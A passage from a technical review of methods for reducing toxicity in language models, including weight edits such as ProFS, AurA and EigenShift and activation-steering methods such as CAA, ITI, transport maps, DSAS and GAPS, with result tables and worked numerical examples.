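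| Pairs | 1/√N + 1/√D | Toxicity, ProFS | Toxicity, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.48 | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 30.6% | 47.4% |
| 500 | 0.08 | 26.8% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 26.6% | 37.6% |

Toxicity under ProFS falls quickly and then levels off, much as the expression does.

The link to DPO comes from a simplified language model in which the probability of the next token y after a text with vector x is proportional to exp(e_y · Wx), where e_y is the token's output embedding. The first DPO update moves W along the average, over all pairs, of

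e_clean x_cleanᵀ − e_toxic x_toxicᵀ

Here e_clean and e_toxic are the embeddings of the next tokens in the two texts. If we replace x_toxic with the factor model, the update contains −e_toxic(Bf)ᵀ, which makes toxic words less likely after toxic text. It also contains terms for μ, the subject and noise, which shrink only as DPO averages over more pairs. Uppaal and colleagues therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of one DPO step.

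The derivation has a gap. B is on the right of this expression, where it relates to W's input, but ProFS multiplies W from the left, which changes its output. A measurement on GPT-2 partly fills the gap. Uppaal and colleagues calculated the actual first DPO gradient G for each MLP block and the ratio ‖PG‖/‖G‖, which relates to the output. The ratio was well above that for a random matrix, and it increased in later layers and with more pairs. This supports the comparison for the first step, but DPO takes many steps, and later ones may change the weights in other directions.

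### What ProFS gains and costs

With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it to 36.4%. With 500 pairs each, ProFS took 16 seconds on one graphics processor and DPO took 187. ProFS harmed language modeling slightly more, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 for DPO.

This shows that ProFS has an advantage when data are scarce, but not that it is better in general. Lee and colleagues trained on about 6,000 such pairs and cut toxicity by 54%, though they measured it with Perspective. ProFS cut toxicity by 44%, and increasing the number of pairs from 500 to 1,000 hardly changed the result.

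Another rival reduces toxicity much further. *DExperts* (2021) leaves the weights alone and combines the model's predictions with those of two smaller models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. The score of each possible next token becomes

z + α(z_expert − z_anti-expert)

If the expert gives a swearword a score of 1, the anti-expert gives it 4 and α is 2, the word's score falls by 6, which divides its odds by about 400. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, DExperts lowered toxicity to 13.9%. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, rose from 18.5 to 26.4 with DExperts but only to 19.0 with ProFS.

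*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) replicated the benefit of DExperts with GPT-2. The share of outputs with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 fell from 4.2% to zero, but DExperts requires running three models instead of one.

ProFS can reach 9.9% toxicity without the centring step, but perplexity then rises to 94.9 and the text becomes incoherent. One continuation of "Bloody Sunday" was a string of computer code. Without centring, the edit also removes the direction μ, which promotes commas, "and", "the" and other frequent tokens that fluent text needs.

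This direction appears in the differences even though the toxic and clean sentences have almost the same average. Because μ is long, small variations between sentences produce large differences along it. If ‖μ‖ is 100, a is 1.1 and a′ is 0.9, the difference along μ is 20 units. Another pair may differ by −20, making the average zero, but SVD uses squares, which don't cancel, so it ranks this direction highly.

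The choice of layers matters too. Editing layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 raised toxicity to 74.6%, and editing all 24 left it at 49.8%. Yang and colleagues' work on DPO suggests a possible reason, though nobody seems to have tested it. Many neurons reduce toxicity, and ProFS removes their contribution along with that of the neurons that increase it. If the neurons that reduce toxicity dominate in early layers, removing both contributions would make the text more toxic.

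In Mistral-7B, the average score on seven reasoning and reading tasks fell from 64.2% to about 63.2% after the edit. The edited model could still discuss the history of a swearword and explain why slurs hurt people, so the edit had not removed these concepts.

Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to a dataset of general preferences. The language model GPT-4o mini judged the edited Mistral's answers better than the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Some of those choices are puzzling. When asked how to build a phishing site, the original model replied that encryption made the plan impossible. GPT-4o mini chose the edited model's answer, which repeated "You can't" in longer and longer sentences and added that the user would "probably succeed".

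### Flipped labels

Raters often disagree about toxicity, so a method should be able to cope with pairs in which someone has swapped the two labels. Suppose there are two pairs and the rows of T are (2, 1) and (1, 2). SVD takes its directions from the matrix TᵀT, which adds up the products of each row with itself:

(2, 1) contributes [[4, 2], [2, 1]]

(1, 2) contributes [[1, 2], [2, 4]]

TᵀT = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

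The main direction is (1, 1), scaled to length one. If someone swaps the labels of the second pair, its row becomes (−1, −2), but its contribution is still [[1, 2], [2, 4]] because each entry is a product of two numbers that have both changed sign. TᵀT and the main direction therefore stay the same. If a method averaged the rows instead, the swap would change its direction from (1.5, 1.5) to (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the correct one.

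The proof in Uppaal and colleagues has this form, but it treats μ as fixed. In the actual algorithm, μ is the average of the vectors with the label "clean", so swapping labels changes it:

μ_new = μ + (1/N) × (sum of the rows of T₀ for the swapped pairs)

Swapped labels move the clean average towards the toxic one. Centring then protects part of the toxic direction from removal and no longer fully protects the direction of the frequent tokens. ProFS as a whole is therefore not completely immune to swapped labels.

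This matters less when μ is long. Suppose μ is (100, 0) and the toxic vectors differ from the clean ones by (0, 4) on average. Swapping half the labels changes μ to (100, 2), which tilts it by about one degree. If μ were (4, 0), it would become (4, 2), and the direction ProFS removes would be 27 degrees away from the toxic one. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-2's toxic and clean averages point in almost exactly the same direction in every layer, so GPT-2 resembles the first case.

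The experimental results are consistent with this. With half the labels swapped, toxicity after ProFS was 28.2% instead of 26.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and perplexity hardly changed. Toxicity after DPO rose from 37.6% to 51.4%, slightly higher than with no treatment.

The immunity also covers only one kind of error. If both sentences in a pair are clean, their difference reflects something other than toxicity, whatever its sign. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "toxic" sentences in their data are not toxic, and ProFS worked anyway, presumably because enough of the others were. But apart from centring, the method doesn't use the labels for which sentence is toxic. It removes whatever differs most within the pairs, so if the toxic sentences were all informal and the clean ones all formal, it could remove informality.

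### AurA weakens neurons that detect toxicity

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treated every neuron as a toxicity detector of its own. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. AurA then calculates the ROC-AUC of these responses and multiplies the neuron's response by

α = 1 − 2(AUC − 0.5)

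for every neuron with an AUC above 50%, and leaves the others alone. A neuron with an AUC of 90% keeps 20% of its response, one with 75% keeps half, and one with 51% keeps 98%. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by α has the same effect, so the change can be permanent. "Neuron" here means any output of a linear layer outside the attention blocks, including the entries that an MLP block adds to the residual stream.

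AurA's gradual scaling works better than setting neurons to zero. In the model MPT-7B, zeroing every neuron with an AUC above 50% raised perplexity above 1,000. Zeroing a smaller, carefully chosen set avoided that sharp rise but reduced toxicity only by a factor of 1.1. AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity from 5.98 to 6.32. Halving the responses of the best-chosen set of neurons reduced toxicity more, by a factor of 2.3, but required a search over two settings for each model.

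Suau and colleagues also weakened random sets of neurons. Perplexity rose and toxicity hardly changed, which shows that the selected neurons affect toxic text in particular.

The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, according to a RoBERTa classifier.

| Model | Toxicity, before and after | Reduction | Perplexity, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
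| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 24% | 29.1 → 28.1 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 44% | 6.0 → 6.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 53% | 9.0 → 9.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 42% | 6.0 → 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 54% | 6.2 → 7.0 |

On GPT-2 XL, AurA also beat DExperts, which reached only 0.321. DExperts did better in the comparison with ProFS, but Suau and colleagues allowed it to raise perplexity by less than two points, and it apparently removes most toxicity only with a larger loss of fluency.

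The classifier and the neuron selection both relied on Jigsaw comments, so the classifier's scores alone would be weak evidence. Suau and colleagues therefore asked people to compare continuations with and without AurA, using 100 prompts for each of seven models and five annotators for each pair. The annotators found AurA's version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%, but also less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2, they found the original more coherent in half the comparisons and AurA's version more coherent in only 7%. Most of the perplexity figures barely show this loss of coherence.

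AurA also reduced factual recall. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Some of the drop occurred because the model gave longer answers with AurA, such as "The Orioles come from Baltimore", when the marking scheme accepted only "Baltimore". With such answers counted as correct, the score still fell by about nine points.

Instructions made less difference than AurA. Asking Falcon-7B-instruct to be polite reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average. AurA alone reduced it by a factor of 2.20, and the two together by a factor of 2.35. AurA also counteracted most hostile instructions. When the prompt told the model not to say anything nice, AurA reduced toxicity from 0.684 to 0.272. When the prompt told it to imitate a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", AurA reduced toxicity only from 0.767 to 0.697, perhaps because the Jigsaw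 comments don't represent foolishness.

### Detecting toxicity and generating it

AurA selects neurons by how they respond when the model processes toxic text, but its aim is to change what the model writes. *Redefining Experts*, the paper that introduced EigenShift, argues that detecting toxic text and generating it are separate functions. A neuron that fires at an insult may help the model recognise the insult and answer calmly. Weakening that neuron could make the model worse at understanding toxic text without making its replies more polite. The paper calls the components behind these functions detection experts and generation experts, and argues that an edit should change only the generation experts.

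The paper looks for generation experts in the output matrix W, which multiplies the final vector h to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. For LLaMA-2, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. SVD splits it into

W = UΣVᵀ

so the score of token t is a sum over 4,096 directions:

score(t) = Σ σᵢ Uₜᵢ (vᵢ · h)

The dot product vᵢ · h measures how far h extends along direction vᵢ, Uₜᵢ measures how much this direction favours token t, and the singular value σᵢ sets the direction's overall strength.

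To find the toxic directions, the researchers let the model write, used a RoBERTa classifier to identify toxic tokens, and collected the vector h from which the model had predicted each token. For every direction they calculated

Δᵢ = (average of vᵢ · h before toxic tokens) − (average before non-toxic tokens)

EigenShift takes the k directions with the largest Δᵢ and multiplies their σᵢ by a factor α < 1. This is equivalent to shrinking h along those directions before multiplying it by the original W. With α = 0, the new matrix is W(I − P), where P projects onto the chosen directions. ProFS also uses a projection, but it removes directions from the outputs of the MLP blocks rather than from the input to the output matrix.

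The published selection rule has a flaw. SVD doesn't determine the sign of vᵢ, because reversing both vᵢ and the matching column of U leaves W unchanged. Reversing vᵢ also reverses the sign of Δᵢ, so a strongly toxic direction can land at the top or bottom of the ranking by accident. Ranking by the absolute value of Δᵢ would avoid this.

EigenShift preserves detection in one sense. It changes only the output matrix, so a linear probe on the hidden states gives any text exactly the same score as before. A company that uses such a probe could keep it, whereas ProFS and AurA change the hidden states and might require a new one. However, the same would be true of any edit to the output matrix alone. The researchers did not ask an edited model to judge whether comments were toxic, which would have tested whether it could still use the information in its hidden states to answer correctly.

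### Why the layer detectors reach only 63%

*Redefining Experts* found that whole layers detected toxicity better than single neurons, but neither did well. On Jigsaw comments, the average ROC-AUC over four models was 63.3% for layers and 54.7% for neurons. Balestriero and colleagues' linear classifier, using spline features and a tenth of the labels, averaged 86.3% on the Jigsaw challenge.

The layer detectors score so low because they don't use the labels to find the boundary. The researchers split each layer's vectors into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups neighbouring points, and then checked how well the clusters matched the toxicity labels. K-means finds the largest division in the data, which may be length or subject. For example, comments about football and politics might lie 10 units apart, while toxic and clean comments lie 2 units apart in another direction, with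 a standard deviation of 1. K-means would then separate football from politics and get a ROC-AUC of 50% for toxicity, while a linear probe trained on the labels would get about 92% from the same vectors. Cluster membership is also binary, so it can't rank comments within a cluster.

The figure for neurons is misleading in the other direction, since it apparently reflects typical neurons and not the best ones. In Suau and colleagues' models, the smallest scaling factors were about 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to AUCs of 85–90%. The best single neurons were therefore far better detectors than these clusters, at least on the comments used to select them.

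*Redefining Experts* makes a stronger point, that many neurons only narrowly pass AurA's threshold of 50% AUC. In Mistral, 23% of neurons exceed 50%, but only 9.5% exceed 55%. With 500 toxic and 2,000 clean comments, the AUC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so many neurons just above 50% may have passed by chance. AurA changes each of them only slightly, but it changes thousands of neurons this way.

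### EigenShift's results, recalculated

*Redefining Experts* compares EigenShift with its own implementation of AurA. Some of its printed percentages don't match its raw figures. For MPT-7B, AurA lowered toxicity from 11.13% to 2.83%, a reduction of 75%, but the paper prints 99.75%. For EigenShift on Falcon-7B, it prints a reduction of 78.86%, but the raw figures give 67%. The table uses the raw figures.

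| Model | Untreated toxicity and perplexity | AurA | Reduction | EigenShift | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 | 11.13%, 6.23 | 3.59%, 19.3 | 68% | 4.71%, 9.84 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89%, 6.26 | 6.75%, 8.26 | 32% | 4.65%, 9.89 | 53% |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80%, 22.14 | 8.10%, 20.64 | 8% | 8.01%, 21.97 | 9% |
| MPT-7B | 11.13%, 6.80 | 2.83%, 7.66 | 75% | 2.33%, 6.90 | 79% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74%, 8.99 | 2.91%, 10.29 | 70% | 3.24%, 9.33 | 67% |

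EigenShift looks best on MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, where it reduced toxicity about as much as AurA with less effect on perplexity. The paper combines the two measures by taking the harmonic mean of the toxicity reduction T and 1/(1 + |ΔP|), where ΔP is the relative change in perplexity. On MPT-7B, the reported scores are 93.9% for AurA and 87.7% for EigenShift, but correcting the error in AurA's toxicity reduction lowers its score to about 81%, below EigenShift's.

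The result for LLaMA-2 is less convincing. AurA loses to EigenShift mainly because of its perplexity of 19.3, but Suau and colleagues measured only 7.96 for AurA on the same model, starting from a similar baseline. That would be better than EigenShift's 9.84. The two papers measured toxicity differently and may have used different Wikipedia texts, but these differences are unlikely to explain why one perplexity is more than twice the other.

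EigenShift's own edit of LLaMA-2 was also drastic. Its headline result uses α = 0 and k = 1,024, which deletes a quarter of the 4,096 directions in the output matrix. Deleting 410 directions left toxicity at 9.21%. One possible explanation is that toxicity doesn't line up with the SVD directions, which are computed from the whole output matrix without regard to toxicity. A single toxic direction can then be spread thinly across hundreds of them.

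The results at the weakest settings also cast doubt on the baseline. Reducing just five directions by 10% appeared to lower toxicity from 11.13% to 9.28%, and deleting the same five gave 9.42%. Such a small edit should not remove a sixth of all toxicity, and deleting the directions should remove more than reducing them by 10%. The unedited model's score may have been high by chance or measured under different conditions. If the true baseline was about 9.4%, the headline reduction would be 50% instead of 58%.

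The method seems to scale well. In LLaMA-70B, it cut toxicity from 11.20% to 5.50%, while perplexity rose only from 4.49 to 4.70. In the five smaller models, scores on multiple-choice exams in algebra, logic and foreign policy changed by at most three points. These exams are a lenient test of an output edit, because the model only has to choose among a few answers.

One of the paper's examples shows a problem with the toxicity measure. Given a prompt about an alleged ringleader, the untreated model continued with a news-style sentence about the rape of a girl, and EigenShift changed "raped" to a phrase about assault. The original sentence describes something terrible but insults nobody, so it isn't toxic under the usual definition. The edit made the report vaguer, yet the classifier scored it as less toxic.

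### ProFS and EigenShift on the same models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, tested both methods with the published models or code. They call ProFS by an earlier name, DETOX. They also proposed a method of their own, because they suspect that directions found by comparing toxic and clean text may predict toxicity without causing it. Their method starts from the gradient of a toxic token's log-probability with respect to the final vector h, which shows how to change h to make the token more likely. For a token with output embedding e_y, this gradient is

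e_y − Σ pⱼeⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of each token j. SVD of many such gradients gives a subspace, and the method removes part of h along it.

The table gives average Detoxify scores and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Untreated | ProFS | EigenShift | Gradient method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 50.4%, 7.7 | 34.8%, 8.9 | 34.6%, 11.6 | 31.4%, 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 39.3%, 9.0 | 28.7%, 10.5 | 24.6%, 13.2 | 25.9%, 12.2 |
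| GPT-J-6B | 50.9%, 13.4 | 42.3%, 16.0 | 44.8%, 25.5 | 36.2%, 15.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54.3%, 30.0 | 24.5%, 33.5 | 54.9%, 30.0 | 53.9%, 30.2 |

ProFS raised perplexity less than EigenShift in the three larger models and reduced toxicity about as much in two of them. The gradient method did better than ProFS on GPT-J and Mistral-7B, though its perplexity on Mistral-7B was slightly higher. Its directions have a narrow causal effect. They come from the embeddings of toxic words, so removing them mainly makes those words less likely. Adding the gradient method to ProFS lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity further, to 29.7%, which suggests that ProFS had left some of these words fairly likely.

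On GPT-2 medium, ProFS more than halved toxicity, while the two methods that act at the output barely reduced it. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. But Lee and colleagues nearly halved toxicity by subtracting a probe's direction after GPT-2's last layer, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The results may differ because erasing a direction has little effect if the component along it is already small, whereas subtracting the direction can push that component well below zero and suppress toxic words.

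## Steering activations while the model writes

Activation steering changes a model's internal vectors as it writes, without changing its weights. An operator can adjust the strength or switch the steering off for a single request, which a permanent weight edit doesn't allow. Early methods apply the same change at every token. Newer ones use a toxicity detector to decide when to intervene, and the best of them cut toxic output by about 90% in some small models while barely changing how well the model predicts Wikipedia text. An accurate detector rarely triggers steering on Wikipedia text, however, so this test provides little evidence of how good the text is when steering is active.

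### Fixed vectors

The basic method, activation addition, runs toxic and clean examples through the model, averages each group's vectors in a chosen layer, and takes the difference:

v = μ_clean − μ_toxic

h ← h + αv

With α = 1, this shift moves the toxic average onto the clean one. The usual version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over many examples.

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method first designed to make answers more truthful, applies the same idea inside the attention blocks. Each head produces its own output vector z. ITI trains a linear probe on every head, keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate, and shifts only those:

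z ← z + ασv

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along v, so heads whose outputs vary more receive a larger shift. If α is 5 and σ is 0.2, the output moves by v.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fixed shift changes the toxic vectors least, on average, among all maps Wh + b that move the toxic average onto the clean one, where h is a toxic vector. The average squared change is the squared distance between the two averages, which is the same for every such map, plus the variance of (W − I)h, which is zero when W is the identity matrix and the map is therefore a fixed shift.

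Two groups of vectors can have the same average but different spreads, and a nonlinear classifier could still tell them apart. Their second map therefore also matches the covariance matrices Σ, which describe how widely the vectors spread in each direction:

W = Σ_toxic^(−1/2) (Σ_toxic^(1/2) Σ_clean Σ_toxic^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_toxic^(−1/2)

b = μ_clean − Wμ_toxic

In one dimension, W is the clean standard deviation divided by the toxic one. If both groups are normally distributed, this is also the optimal-transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement.

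They applied each map at every step of writing, but only to vectors closer to the toxic average than to the clean one. This rule worked better than a trained classifier. They preferred steering to erasing because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from clean text might write toxic text more often.

The table shows results for GPT-2 large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity is computed on the generated text using the larger GPT-2 XL.

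| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Share scored as toxic | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Matching averages | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Matching averages and covariances | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

Matching the covariances did about as well as further training, without changing any weights, but DExperts had both lower toxicity and lower perplexity. The figures for the competing methods come from a 2023 paper, so changes to Perspective may have affected the comparison. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted their maps to the last token of complete sentences but used them in the middle of sentences, and they suspect this mismatch hurt the results.

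### Transport maps

Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced activation transport (AcT), which treats every entry of the vector separately. For each entry, AcT sorts the toxic values a and the clean values b, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line through the pairs. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, give the formulas:

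slope = Cov(a, b) / Var(a)

intercept = average of b − slope × average of a

Suppose one entry has the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for four toxic texts and 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four clean ones. The averages are 6 and 1.5, so a fixed shift subtracts 4.5 from every toxic value. The linear function T(x) = 0.25x maps each toxic value exactly to its clean counterpart.

| | Original values | After the fixed shift | After transport |
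| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic texts | 0, 4, 8, 12 | −4.5, −0.5, 3.5, 7.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Clean texts | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −4.5, −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |

The fixed shift moves every clean text below the normal clean range but leaves two toxic texts above it. The transport map puts all eight values within the range, although it moves the clean texts' values closer together.

This advantage exists only because the toxic values are more spread out than the clean ones. If both groups have the same spread, the slope is 1 and the transport map is the same as the fixed shift. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points this out for whole vectors. If the clean values are more spread out, the slope is greater than 1, and the map moves the average clean text further than the fixed shift does.

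The slope seems to matter little for toxicity. With AcT on the attention layers of Gemma-2-2B, 0.90% of continuations were toxic, compared with 1.06% for a version that only shifts each entry. The standard deviations were 0.33 and 0.17 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Steering one layer also changes the vectors that reach the next, so Rodriguez and colleagues fitted the layers in order, with the earlier maps already switched on. This worked slightly better than fitting them all to the unsteered model. A later method, LinEAS, trains the maps of all layers together. It minimises the distance between the sorted steered values and the sorted clean values, summed over all layers and entries.

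Dixon and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set designed to provoke toxic text, using a language model to judge toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, AcT lowered the share of toxic continuations from 21.9% to 9.8%, and LinEAS lowered it to 8.3%. In Llama-3.2-3B, AcT lowered it only from 22.4% to 19.3%, while LinEAS lowered it to 11.5%.

They also gave more weight to the examples that best express toxicity, which they found by estimating how much more toxic the model's preferred completions would become if training had emphasised each one. With these weights, toxicity with LinEAS fell further, to 7.3% in Gemma and 9.7% in Llama, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed the same. With AcT, the same weights reduced Llama's MMLU score from 56% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and toxicity was no lower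 than with ordinary AcT.

### A detector as the switch

Fixed vectors and transport maps both assume that the current text needs correcting, but most text doesn't. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, present a method (DSAS) that uses a linear probe to set the strength for each token. If T is any steering map and t is a token's vector, the new vector is

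(1 − g(t)) × t + g(t) × T(t), with g(t) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ · t + b))

The gate g is the probe's estimated probability that the vector comes from toxic text. A value near 0 leaves the vector almost unchanged, and a value near 1 applies almost the full map. Suppose the gate in the example above is 1/(1 + e^−(x − 5)). A clean text with the value 3 then has a gate of 0.12 and moves only to 2.7, instead of 0.75. A toxic text with the value 12 has a gate of 0.999 and moves to 3.0. A false alarm does less harm than in a filter that blocks text, since it only changes the model's vectors.

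The method needs little data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences, 32 clean ones as targets for the map, and 32 more clean ones to train the gate. They trained the gate on the average vector of each sentence because the labels don't identify which tokens make a sentence toxic. With so few examples, a probe on the full vector could separate toxic from clean sentences by chance, so they reduced the vectors to five dimensions before training the gate.

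They tested the gate with three steering methods on TET prompts and scored the output with a RoBERTa classifier. For each method, they report results at the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity on Wikipedia text within 5% of the untreated model's and the MMLU score within 3%. The table gives toxicity and perplexity. CAST is an earlier conditional method that switches steering fully on or off.

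| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 25.5%, 13.7 | 18.5%, 14.8 | 29.4%, 10.7 |
| CAA | 13.7%, 14.3 | 4.5%, 15.5 | 14.2%, 11.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6%, 14.2 | 3.5%, 14.8 | 9.8%, 11.0 |
| ITI | 16.5%, 14.0 | 7.0%, 15.0 | 18.8%, 11.0 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8%, 14.1 | 3.2%, 14.9 | 13.8%, 11.1 |
| LinEAS | 9.8%, 14.0 | 6.5%, 14.8 | 15.6%, 11.0 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0%, 14.3 | 2.3%, 15.5 | 12.8%, 11.1 |
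| CAST | 11.5%, 14.3 | 14.1%, 14.8 | 11.1%, 11.1 |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, but on the largest model CAST, another conditional method, did better than DSAS with ITI or LinEAS.

The researchers also trained the gate and the LinEAS map together. This requires a penalty for changing the vectors of the clean control sentences, because otherwise training opens the gate for everything. Joint training reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.9% but didn't improve on the separately trained gate in Qwen2.5-7B.

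### Gates for single dimensions

When the DSAS gate opens, it changes every entry of the vector. GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, adds two gates that select which entries to change. The first is fixed in advance and keeps an entry only if its own ROC-AUC for toxicity is at least seven standard errors from 50%. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUC below 39% or above 61%.

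The second gate depends on the current token. For each entry, GAPS fits one normal distribution to the toxic examples and another to the clean ones, and steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. The full update is

h ← h + α × g(h) × (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

where m₁ and m₂ are lists of ones and zeros and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues tested GAPS on *RealToxicityPrompts* with the same limits on damage as the DSAS experiments. The table again gives toxicity and perplexity.

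| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 6.52%, 16.1 | 6.42%, 13.4 |
| DSAS | 3.52%, 15.8 | 4.06%, 13.8 |
| DSAS with the fixed gate | 2.06%, 16.3 | 3.18%, 14.0 |
| DSAS with the token-dependent gate | 1.26%, 15.3 | 1.86%, 14.1 |
| DSAS with both gates (GAPS) | 0.48%, 16.5 | 2.32%, 14.1 |

The token-dependent gate accounted for most of the improvement. It also worked better than a simpler rule that steers an entry whenever its value is typical of toxic text, even if the value is equally typical of clean text. Adding the fixed gate helped in Gemma but not in Qwen.

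Part of GAPS's lead over DSAS may come from how the two were compared. Fereidouni and colleagues steered only layer 15, with a fixed vector, whereas the original DSAS has a gate in every steered layer and often uses a better map. In the original DSAS study, DSAS with LinEAS cut Gemma-2-2B's toxicity by 88%, close to the 93% that GAPS achieved in Gemma-3-4B, although the prompts and models differ. Both studies also chose the best steering strength using the test results, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

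The token-dependent gate can also push a value in the wrong direction when the toxic values are more spread out than the clean ones. In the one-dimensional example, a value of −3 is far below the normal range for clean text. It is about 100 times as likely under the wide toxic distribution as under the narrow clean one, so the gate opens and subtracts another 4.5. Also checking that the value is on the toxic side of the clean average would prevent this.

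### Choosing heads by a causal criterion

ITI selects the heads that best detect toxicity, but a head can detect toxic text without helping to produce it. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that a text would be toxic with a certain feature and not toxic without it. If 60 out of 100 texts would be toxic with or without the feature, 30 only with it, and 10 in neither case, the PNS is 0.3.

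Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so the method estimates a lower bound from ordinary data. It first predicts a text's toxicity from a head's output z and from c, a list of 32 numbers that summarises what all the heads have in common, such as the topic:

toxicity ≈ β₀ + β · z + γ · c

A head's score is then, up to a constant factor, the sum over all texts of

(β · z̃)² + 2(β · z̃)(γ · c̃)

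where z̃ and c̃ are the differences from the average. A head scores highly if its own contribution to the prediction varies a lot between texts.

The calculation uses recorded activations and labels without changing anything in the model, so a head that detects toxicity but doesn't help produce it could still get a high score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully identified causes and that the method assumes that c captures everything that affects both the heads and the labels. The case for PNS therefore depends on whether steering the selected heads works better.

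The tests covered four models and three datasets, and used Detoxify to measure toxicity. Average toxicity was lower with heads chosen by PNS than with heads chosen by probes in all 12 combinations, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs. For LLaMA-3-8B on sentences based on *ToxiGen*, steering reduced toxicity from 0.250 to 0.208 with heads chosen by probes and to 0.183 with heads chosen by PNS. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 19.4 with heads chosen by probes but stayed at 13.0 with heads chosen by PNS.

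Two people who didn't know which method produced each text also rated 60 LLaMA outputs. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.203 with probe-selected heads and to 0.184 with PNS-selected heads. If both raters judged 60 outputs per method, the difference between the two selection methods is about two ratings out of 120.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the single steering vector with one calculated for each input by averaging the differences between toxic and clean versions of the 256 most similar examples. This lowered LLaMA's toxicity further, from 0.183 to 0.173, but perplexity rose to 14.8, and searching for similar examples slows the model down.

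### Shrinking a toxic subspace

The gradient method of Singh, Xu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Representation Surgery*, finds its subspace from the model's own toxic output. They had each model continue 2,000 provocative prompts, then masked one token at a time and counted a token as toxic if masking it lowered the classifier's score enough. The gradients of these tokens' log-probabilities give the toxic subspace. If P projects onto it, the final vector h becomes

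h − βPh

This change is proportional to h's component in the subspace. With β = 0.5, a component of 4 falls to 2, and a vector with no component in the subspace does not change. In the one-dimensional example, β = 0.75 would give the same map as transport, 0.25x, but only because the fitted line passes through zero. In general, this method shrinks a component towards zero, whether or not zero is a normal value for clean text.

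In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell steadily as β increased, but perplexity rose sharply from about β = 0.7, so the researchers chose 0.5. Applying the method in early or middle layers did little, which makes sense because the gradients describe how to change the final vector.

Conditional steering also helped with this method. Steering Mistral at every token gave a toxicity of 31.4% and a perplexity of 9.2. Steering more strongly, but only where a classifier predicted toxicity, lowered these to 28.6% and 8.6.

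### Searching for each prompt separately

Saglam and Kalogerias learn no direction at all. Their method, TIDE, searches for a new change to the embeddings X of each prompt. If Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the continuation, they estimate the direction in which it rises by adding random noise U to the embeddings N times and averaging

U × [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ

where μ sets the size of the noise. Noise that makes the continuation more toxic gets a positive weight, and the method then moves the embeddings the opposite way. The changes are so small that every embedding remains closest to its original token, so the prompt still reads the same.

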